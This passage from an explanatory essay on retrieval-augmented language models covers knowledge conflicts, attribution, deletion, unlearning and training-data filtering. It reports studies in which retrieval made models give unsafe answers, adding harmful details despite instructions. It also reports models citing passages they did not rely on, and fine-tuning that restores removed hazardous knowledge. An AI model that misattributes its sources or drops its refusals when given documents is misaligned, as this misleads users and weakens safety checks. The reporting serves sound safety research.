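The result also depends on how firmly the model has learned its own answer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models tend to rely on their weights for well-known facts and on retrieved text when they are less certain. *MillStone* (2025) describes tests with 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence, in which models were receptive to outside evidence but preferred evidence that agreed with what they had learned. Larger models favoured evidence that came later in the input, so the order of the passages may change the answer.

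Facts that change over time or that people dispute are especially hard to correct with retrieved text. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted a model's resistance to retrieved text better than the fact's popularity did. This is a problem for retrieval, because changing facts are one of the main reasons to use it.

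A model can also follow retrieved text when it should not. On tasks that called for GPT-5.2's own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the input included a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) found that stronger instructions could change models' scores but did not change the overall pattern, so an operator can't solve the problem just by telling the model which source to trust. A model that reliably follows corrections in a datastore will probably also follow mistakes there and text that an attacker has planted.

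Software can help trace an answer to its sources by running the model with and without the retrieved passages and comparing the results. But this takes longer, and such systems tend to rely too readily on fluent passages.

Keeping contested text out of training may help more. If the model never learned when the council planned to close its swimming pool, it has no old date to conflict with the corrected article in the datastore. This is only an inference, because these experiments used ordinary models. The approach would not help if the model learned the old date from another site.

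### Can harmless documents make a model less safe?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but they do much of that training without retrieved documents in the input. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether models still refuse when a system adds retrieval. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without retrieval and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question. They told the models to use only those paragraphs. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

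Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama 3 8B was one of the safest models without retrieval, but its share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with it. The number of risk categories in which it gave unsafe answers also rose, from 7 to all 16.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so the researchers also checked the retrieved paragraphs. Only 5.3% of the sets of retrieved paragraphs included one that two AI judges both considered unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

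| Model | Without retrieval | With safe paragraphs | With at least one unsafe paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe paragraphs were rare, but they made unsafe answers much more likely. About 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came with paragraphs that the judges considered safe. Gemma's low figures are misleading because it used documents poorly and also refused 22% of a set of harmless questions.

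An and colleagues found two ways in which safe text led to unsafe answers. Sometimes a model repurposed the information, for instance by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on avoiding pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its weights, despite instructions to use only the documents. Explicitly allowing the models to use their own knowledge made little difference to the share of unsafe answers. An operator therefore can't assume that telling a model to use only the supplied documents will keep its learned knowledge out of its answers.

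The researchers suspect that a request to summarise documents differs too much from the situations covered in safety training. Even one document could change a model's behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the possible causes more carefully. They tested five open models, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models gave harmful answers most often when the documents included the answer. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, answered 15.9% of the questions accurately without documents and 82.9% with documents that included the answer.

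Documents on the same topic had a much less consistent effect. Harmfulness returned to roughly its original level or below in three models, rose slightly in one, and rose clearly in Qwen. Random documents produced the safest answers, partly because models replied that the documents did not contain the information. A long input alone therefore does not seem to cause the problem.

The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so they do not contradict each other. They suggest that harmless retrieved text weakens refusals in some models but not in all. Neither study tested current commercial models. An operator who wants to know whether a system is safe has to test it with retrieval switched on, since the model may be less safe with retrieval than without it.

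### The argument for paying authors through retrieval

Loukides and O'Reilly (2023), in *Copyright, AI, and Provenance*, argue that authors should be paid when a system's output uses their work, but not when a developer trains on it. They think this is impossible with an ordinary chatbot because nobody can connect its words to particular training texts. RAG makes that connection possible because the software records which documents it gave the model. If a system reproduces a currency conversion program from a book, the operator can identify the book and pay royalties. In a shorter version for Project Syndicate, they urge regulators to hold companies accountable for failing to compensate authors.

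O'Reilly's company publishes technical books, so it would benefit from such payments. But a retrieval log does provide evidence that an ordinary chatbot cannot.

It is difficult to determine how much each source contributed to an answer. Loukides and O'Reilly acknowledge that it may be hard to attribute, say, 23% of an answer to one source and 42% to another, and that the model itself supplies much of the connecting language. The log lists the passages given to the model, which may include some that had no effect on the answer.

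A nearest-neighbour model comes closer to providing such percentages, because each stored passage adds a known amount to the probability of the next word. In the earlier swimming pool example, the datastore supplied 0.15 of the final probability of 0.1875 for "March", or 80%. But the method is slow, and the 80% applies to only one word, which states a fact that copyright doesn't protect.

### How accurate are the citations?

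Most people who use a chatbot can see its citations but not its logs. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers took ten news articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

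The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but only 15 of its 200 answers expressed doubt.

A licensing deal did not guarantee accurate citations. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, although the newspaper's owner had a deal with OpenAI. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, but Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites for three of ten articles. If payments depended on citations, the wrong publisher could be paid for these answers.

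Identifying an excerpt is an unusual task, so the Tow Center's error rate does not measure how often chatbots miscite news in ordinary use. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested that more directly. In their study, journalists at public broadcasters judged chatbots' answers to news questions. It covered 2,709 answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

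EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing trouble. The full report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in less than 25% of each competitor's.

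Chatbots were already improving. The BBC had found significant problems in 51% of answers about its own news in an earlier study, compared with 37% in the later one, according to ASIS, an association for security professionals. Developers have since released much better models, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to current error rates.

### Did the model use the source it cited?

An accurate citation may not show how the model produced its answer. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It could answer from its weights, then cite a retrieved passage that agrees. The citation would help a reader check the answer, even though the passage played no part in producing it.

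*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also affected the statement. The paper calls the Berlin case post-rationalisation because the model adds a justification to an answer it already had.

They looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that its developer, Cohere, had trained to cite sources:

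1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a few words that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of a different passage.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage.

The added words gave the model no new information, so they should not have led it to cite the passage. But it cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant and the first answer had not cited it, in 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else, and in 12% when the passage was random.

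Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, and added a control in which they left out the copied words. The control exposed a flaw in one way of counting. Passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer received a citation 79–90% of the time after the researchers added the copied words, and 100% of the time in the control. The researchers had chosen those passages because the model cited them, so a high rate was inevitable and is not strong evidence of unfaithful citation.

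In the cleaner test, the researchers altered relevant passages that the model had not cited. On three Wikipedia-based question sets, 9–15% of the citations moved to the altered passage. On a fourth set, based on web pages, only 2.9% did. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the article about Ledger was still in its input.

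Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built by training the same model with rewards for correct answers. Two of the agents cited about as faithfully as the original model, and one did slightly worse. The training did not encourage faithful citation, because an agent earned the same reward whether or not it cited the source it had used.

These experiments show that matching words can attract a citation, but a citation that stays in place may still be unfaithful. A more direct test is to remove the cited passage and ask the question again. If the answer reliably changes, the passage probably mattered. If it stays the same, the model may have used another passage or its weights, or it may have used the cited passage without needing it. The test should be easier to interpret when the developer has kept the disputed text out of training, because the weights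 are then less likely to supply the same answer.

### Estimating the influence of training data

To find out whether a training document affected an answer, a developer could remove the document, retrain the model and ask again. That would cost far too much for a large model, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result:

influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g lists the changes that training on a text would make to the weights. A document gets a high score if training on it would push the weights in much the same direction as training on the answer. H⁻¹ adjusts the score because the same change matters more in some weights than in others.

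*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this method, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion weights and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. The paper tested TrackStar on about 5,400 facts and compared it with an ordinary keyword search.

The text that states a fact is often not the text that most affects the model's answer. Keyword search put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when the researchers trained the model a little more on the passages each method had found, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than 2.5 times as much as keyword search's did.

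In one example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage TrackStar ranked as most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name. If payments were based on influence, the owner of that page could be paid for an answer about someone the page does not mention. However, Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew larger and trained on more text.

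In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence estimates by retraining small models. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without sentences related to the facts they were testing. The first model learned 261 facts that the second did not. For those facts, they examined the ten training sentences that one of the most reliable methods ranked as most influential. Only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. They warn that errors in influence estimates could lead to unfair payments.

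A developer might also be able to lower the payments without breaking any rules. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 20 books and treated 15 of them as the work of authors entitled to payment. They then trained it further on those 15 and made it partly unlearn the others. Influence scores tend to fall for text that a model has learned well, because further training on it would change the weights less. The 15 books' share of payments fell by 62.5% under one attribution method and 16.7% under another.

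The unlearning that produced that large reduction also lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the authors' text from 68% to 48%, although an AI judge still recognised their styles. With gentler unlearning, accuracy fell to 58% and payments fell by 36% and 15%. A commercial developer would probably not accept either loss of accuracy, but the experiment shows that ordinary training decisions can change what authors receive.

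*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick an attribution method that supports their claim and ignore unfavourable results from other methods. In court, each side could hire an expert who ranks the same documents differently.

### Matching an answer to training text

Searching the training data for the answer's exact wording is simpler. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect. It searches 3.2 billion documents, with 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds:

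1. The software finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those with the least common combinations of words, which are usually the longer and more distinctive ones.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation.

The search is fast because the software sorts the positions in the training data in advance by the text that follows each one, as a dictionary sorts words. It can then find a matching phrase without reading every document.

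In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found web pages with the same words. The match proves that the wording was in the training data, but the model may have learned the fact from other pages that phrased it differently. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

The method also misses copies with a few words changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, so the tool had difficulty finding the source of longer passages. A paraphrased news article would be similarly hard to trace.

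### What a rights holder can prove

A publisher may want to prove that a developer copied an article, that a model used it, or that the developer owes a fee. Each kind of evidence supports some of these claims better than others.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval log | The system placed the article in the model's input | That the article affected the answer |
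| Citation | The product named the publisher as a source, rightly or wrongly | That the model relied on the article |
| Repeated answers with and without the article | The answer depended on the article, if it reliably changes | That the model ignored the article, if the answer stays the same |
| Influence estimate | The article may have affected the model during training | That the model copied the article, or what share of a fee its owner should get |
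| Exact match with training data | The same wording was in the training set | That the model learned the wording from this article |

None of this evidence proves infringement by itself. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) likewise points out that finding an image in a dataset does not prove that a model reproduced it or that the developer lacked permission.

A publisher's biggest obstacle is often getting access to evidence. Anyone can save a chatbot's citations, but the developer normally holds the logs, weights and training data, and a publisher without a contract may need a court order to see them. Outsiders can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a text, but *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that creators then have to discover the violation, prove it and take legal action themselves.

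A publisher with a retrieval licence is in a stronger position if the contract lets an auditor inspect the logs. The developer could pay a fee each time its software places an article in a model's input, without either side having to measure the article's influence. The publisher would sometimes be paid for an article that had no effect on the answer, but the fee would not cover what the model had learned from the publisher's articles in training.

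## Is information easier to delete from a datastore than from a model?

An operator can delete a document from a datastore in minutes, although finding every copy may take much longer. To remove the same document from a model's weights, a developer has to retrain the model or use unlearning, which often damages other knowledge and sometimes only hides the text. But deleting the document from the datastore is of little use if the model also learned it in training.

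Suppose the woman whose local newspaper reported her fraud charge but not her acquittal has a valid claim to erasure under the GDPR, and a chatbot's operator agrees to delete the story.

### Finding every copy

The operator searches the datastore for her name and finds the story. The software has probably split it into several passages, each with its own vector, so the operator has to delete all of them. Many vector databases at first only mark an entry as deleted, so searches skip it, and erase the data later when they rebuild that part of the index.

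When an operator deletes a story about a woman from its datastore, copies republished by other websites may remain. A search for her name would miss a copy that misspells it or calls her "a 43-year-old accountant". Before deleting the original, the operator can use that story's vectors to look for passages with a similar meaning. The crawler may also fetch the story again unless the operator keeps a list of pages to skip, and that list is also a record connected to her.

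More copies may exist outside the datastore, in cached pages, backups, saved answers to common questions and logs of past conversations. If the developer has trained a newer model on saved answers, that model's weights may also contain the fraud charge, and deleting the story won't remove it from them.

The vectors matter because someone may be able to turn them back into text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to guess the text behind a vector, then repeatedly correct the guess by comparing its vector with the original. The method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly and recovered people's full names from the vectors of clinical notes. Longer texts were harder to recover word for word, and the method requires access to the encoder. Still, an operator that deletes the story but keeps its vectors may have kept her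 name and the charge.

### What Perplexity stores

Encyclopaedia Britannica's lawsuit against Perplexity illustrates how much data a retrieval company keeps. Minerva26's *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now* (2026) describes a dispute over evidence from two Perplexity databases. One is the index of web content that Perplexity searches. The other is a log of what each user asked, how the system chose and ranked the material it retrieved, the instructions it sent to the language model, and the answer.

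In the earlier case, Perplexity had already given Dow Jones two snapshots of the index, totalling more than 300 terabytes, and over 100 terabytes of logs. Moreno (2026) reports in *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs* that in April 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of logs and rejected its argument that this was too burdensome. Britannica received the same material and asked for ten more months. Magistrate Judge Cave found the request relevant but disproportionate, and ordered one more snapshot and six more months of logs.

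A single news story could therefore be in the live index, in several snapshots, and in the log entry for every question that retrieved it. Deleting it from the live index stops the system from using it in new answers but leaves the other copies.

Searching those copies may be expensive. Perplexity first told Britannica that hosting the extra data would cost $12,000 to $14,000 a month, then raised its estimate to hundreds of thousands. The judge was sceptical and made Britannica pay only the $6,000 a month it had offered. Kelly Twigger, who runs Minerva26, suspects that the first estimate left out the cost of getting the data out of long-term storage. If so, an operator would face a similar cost when searching old logs for one woman's name.

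### When a court forbids deletion

An operator may also have to keep data that someone has asked it to delete. The news publishers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. The preservation order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and many businesses that built products on OpenAI's models, but not customers on its Enterprise or education plans. Judge Stein refused to reconsider the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought the court could infer that some users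 would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving new logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

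That November, OpenAI (2025) objected to an order to give the publishers 20 million conversations. It said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's answers.

So for more than four months, OpenAI had to keep even a European user's deleted chats. The order covered logs, not the material a chatbot searches. An operator in the same position could still remove the fraud story from its datastore and stop showing it to users, but it could not erase any record of the story in its logs.

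### Retraining, whole or in shards

The most reliable way to delete the story from a model is to remove it from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is often prohibitively expensive for large models. A developer could handle many requests in one retraining run, but the GDPR normally gives it only a month to respond to each. In an example from *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Bob asks for deletion 31 days after Alice does, so the developer can't delay Alice's request to handle both together.

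A method called SISA makes retraining cheaper by limiting how much of the system each document can affect:

1. The developer divides the training set into separate parts, called shards.
2. It trains one model on each shard and saves copies of the model along the way.
3. The system combines the models' predictions, for example by averaging the probabilities they give the next word.
4. To delete a document, the developer finds its shard, goes back to the last copy saved before training reached the document, and retrains that one model from there.

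With 20 equal shards, a single request requires retraining on at most 5% of the data. This advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If k requests fall on S shards at random, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

If training data is split into 20 shards, with a separate model trained on each, and each deletion request affects one shard at random, an expected 64% of the models will need retraining after 20 requests and 92% after 50. If a republished copy of the deleted material is in a second shard, that shard's model must be retrained too.

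The developer could use more shards, but then it has more models to train and maintain, as *SoK* (2026) points out. Each model is also trained on less text, which is a serious drawback for language models because they improve with more data. FlexOlmo's removable modules follow a similar idea, but they share a public model that has already learned the language.

A developer also has to choose this design before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can add it afterwards to a model such as Llama 3, because every document may have affected all the weights.

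### Unlearning by further training

Most unlearning methods change the existing weights instead. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model that had never trained on the deleted text. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give a formal version of this goal. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce slightly different models. For every set B of possible models, an unlearning method should satisfy

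P(unlearned model in B) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in B) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exactly equivalent to retraining. Larger values allow a bigger difference. Nobody can measure these probabilities directly for a large model, so researchers test what the model says and whether they can detect that it trained on the text.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training by shifting the weights to make each word of the fraud story less likely. It has no built-in stopping point, so it can ruin the model's ability to write.

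Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, reduces the push as the text becomes less likely. Compared with gradient ascent, the strength of the push is

w = 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

where r is the passage's current probability divided by its original probability, and β controls how quickly the push fades. At the start, r is 1 and so is w. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1. With that value, if each token in a 100-token passage becomes about 1.6 times less likely, the whole passage becomes about 10²⁰ times less likely, and w falls to about 0.02. By then the push has almost stopped.

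### What TOFU and MUSE found

To test unlearning, researchers need to know exactly where a model learned something. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) solved this by inventing 200 authors and writing 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They trained a model on the full set, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors while remembering the rest.

One study of unlearning compared the probability a model gave to a reworded right answer with the probabilities it gave to several wrong ones. A model that retains an author's birthplace will give the right answer a higher probability even if it no longer repeats the original sentence. A statistical test then checked whether the unlearned model's results matched those of a model that had never trained on the authors to be forgotten. None of the four unlearning methods tested was effective at removing information about those authors.

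*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) soon improved results on TOFU, reporting a score of 0.99 out of 1 for forgetting two authors. When older methods were used to make a model forget 10 or 20 authors, the model's answers about them were mostly nonsense. The newer method trains a helper model to remember what the main model should forget, then subtracts the helper's predictions from the main model's. The main model's weights do not change, so they still contain the facts. A method can therefore score nearly perfectly on TOFU by hiding information without removing it.

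Lee and colleagues tested eight methods of making a model forget real text. The models had 7 billion weights, and the text was either the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles totalling 0.8 million tokens. Most methods reduced both word-for-word copying and correct answers about the text, to varying degrees. But they often made the model worse at answering questions about related material it was supposed to keep, such as fan-written pages about Harry Potter. The damage grew when the researchers tried to remove more text or made several removal requests in a row.

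Only one of the eight methods avoided serious privacy leaks. The researchers tested for leaks by checking whether software could distinguish forgotten articles from articles the model had never seen. This can be possible if the model still predicts the forgotten articles unusually well, or if unlearning has made it predict them unusually badly. If the model responded abnormally to the name of the woman in the fraud story, that might reveal that the developer had removed something about her.

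These tests are probably easier than her case in one way, because the researchers knew exactly what to remove, while the developer of a commercial model may not know every document that mentions her. They are probably harder in another way, because the model may have learned far less from one local story than from seven famous novels. Maini and colleagues are more hopeful about facts that appear only a few times in the training data.

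### What comes back after unlearning

Compression can accidentally undo unlearning. Developers often store each weight with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and compression then rounds it to the nearest tenth, the result is 0.4, the same as it would have been without unlearning. Unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities are especially vulnerable because they make only small changes to the weights.

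Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured this effect in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). With unlearning methods that protected the models' other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to 4 bits per weight, which allows only 16 different values, that rose to 83%. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that recovering the text this way requires no clever prompt or retraining.

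Newer unlearning methods hold up better under compression. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale* kept memorisation low on both of Lee and colleagues' test sets after 4-bit compression. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) perturbs about 0.1% of the weights during unlearning so that the result still holds if the weights change slightly. On the BBC articles, its compressed model stayed close to the uncompressed one. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that its own method still generally worked less well at 4 bits than at 8.

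Further training can also bring knowledge back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested this by making models forget some of TOFU's invented authors, then training them on those authors again. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly recovered the facts. Those unlearned with the paper's own method recovered them more slowly, but still faster than models retrained from scratch. Any model can learn facts from new training, so recovery alone proves little, but a model that relearns facts faster than one that never knew them has probably kept some trace of them.

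Users may be able to recover unlearned knowledge without changing the model's weights. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists two simpler methods: sampling the model's less likely answers as well as its most likely one, and repeating key words in the question. A developer that releases its weights has even less control, since anyone can compress the model or train it further.

### Can a model produce what it never read?

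Bogen and colleagues argue that even perfect removal would not guarantee that a model never produces the deleted information. They distinguish removal, which takes away the influence of training data, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Even if a developer deleted every document containing someone's phone number, the model could still generate the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It might also infer a person's health problem from details in the user's question and patterns in other people's records.

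Their best evidence comes from CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. The training set had no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's holiday photographs with Mickey in them. When the researchers asked for "Mickey Mouse", the model drew a recognisable one.

The example is stronger evidence that developers overlook copies than that models can recreate deleted information from nothing. The phone number is a weaker example, because a model that picked seven digits at random would have a one-in-ten-million chance of getting a particular number right. The European Data Protection Board asks whether extracting someone's data is very unlikely, not impossible, so such a remote chance should not count for much. Inferring someone's health is a more realistic risk, and deleting that person's records does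 little to prevent it.

Removal and suppression also meet different legal demands. If the woman objects that the developer had no lawful basis for training on her data, removing the data addresses her complaint, but filtering the chatbot's answers does not. If she objects to what the chatbot tells people, a filter may help her more. But a filter that blocks the fraud charge has to detect it, so the operator may need to keep the information she wants deleted.

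Marino and colleagues accept many of the technical limits but want researchers and lawmakers to close the gaps rather than abandon unlearning. They also argue that some uses don't need perfect removal. For instance, a developer that unlearns mislabelled medical data can judge success by whether the model becomes accurate enough. This is a fair point about accuracy, but it doesn't help much with erasure requests, which the paper leaves aside.

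Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* that even perfect unlearning would not undo the copying a developer did to train the model. They compare the developer to a thief who returns stolen goods, which may reduce the punishment but does not erase the theft. Their argument assumes that unlicensed training is illegal, which Judges Alsup and Chhabria did not accept in the cases they decided. Where it is illegal, they are right about past copying, and the same reasoning applies to an article that an operator unlawfully copied into a datastore and later deleted. Unlearning could still affect future liability in a country that treats memorised text in the weights as a copy, provided that it removes the text rather than hiding it.

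### The weights must not hold the same information

Deleting the fraud story from a datastore works well if the model has never learned it. The operator may have to search old logs and backups, but it knows what to look for and can check that each copy is gone. If the model was trained on the story, it may still repeat the accusation without retrieving anything, as Pythia could predict the Harry Potter novels without a datastore.

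An operator can test for this problem by turning retrieval off and asking about the woman in several ways. If the model describes the charge correctly, deleting the story from the datastore was not enough. If it doesn't, the operator has some reassurance but no proof, because a different prompt or a compressed version of the model might still reveal the charge.

To get the full advantage of a datastore, a developer therefore has to keep the story and any republished copies out of training from the start. This includes the training of the encoder and any later model.

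## Would such a design make dangerous knowledge easier to remove?

Keeping dangerous text out of training works better than trying to remove the knowledge afterwards, and a datastore would let a provider decide who may search that text. But a developer that filters its training data for copyright or privacy reasons would probably remove mostly harmless text and keep a lot of hazardous science. And a model that never learned the dangerous material can still use it if someone adds a document containing it to the input.

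Dual-use knowledge, such as virology or computer security, helps some people prevent attacks and could help others carry them out. If this knowledge were kept in a datastore, a provider could leave out the most dangerous documents or restrict them to vetted researchers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests this arrangement for models that a company hosts itself. Like the hospital's permissions for payroll files, it works only if the weights do not hold the same information. EleutherAI's post about the study, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, argues that a model that lacks dangerous knowledge is unlikely to help with it, even after someone has disabled the model's refusals.

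### Filtering hazards out of the training data

Researchers often measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published in 2024. The questions test background knowledge that someone planning an attack might need, but the answers are fairly harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

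They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered the text in three steps:

1. A language model read about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology and listed 6,178 technical terms.
2. Software searched every training document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
3. Under the strict filter, the researchers discarded the rest. Under a looser one, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put back those it judged harmless.

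With the strict filter, the model's score on the harder version fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the same as guessing. Its score on the ordinary multiple-choice version fell from 43.0% to 35.4%, so some knowledge or test-taking skill remained. The strict filter hardly changed the average over four general tests, which was 55.5% compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. With the looser filter, the average was 57.9%. Even the version of the filter that used the most computation added less than 1% to the total.

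The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on hazardous-biology papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those added protections.

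Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch. The score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

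(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that know much more. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

They also found that a classifier that does well in testing can still do badly in use. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was their most accurate classifier on test documents written by a model. But when they used it to double-check the documents a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model's hazardous knowledge went up slightly instead of down.

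A filter can also remove individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing only the medical tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than removing whole documents. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical papers no better than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for whole-document filtering. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

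### How much text does it take to restore the knowledge?

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, are less optimistic about filtering alone. They also used medicine as a stand-in, and trained a model on text from which they had removed the most medical fifth. They then fine-tuned it on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. A model with a billion weights needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly the length of one novel.

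Their own method uses some of the removed documents, taking one step of gradient ascent on a batch of medical text after every 50 ordinary training steps. The model has time to recover its other abilities during training, which it would not have afterwards. Restoring the medical knowledge then took about 20 times as many tokens, though the total was still only 2.1 million, or about 20 novels.

These figures look very different from O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens, probably partly because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues asked their model for particular facts. Asking for facts is closer to testing the danger itself, but the prediction results are a reason not to treat 300 million tokens as a general measure of safety.

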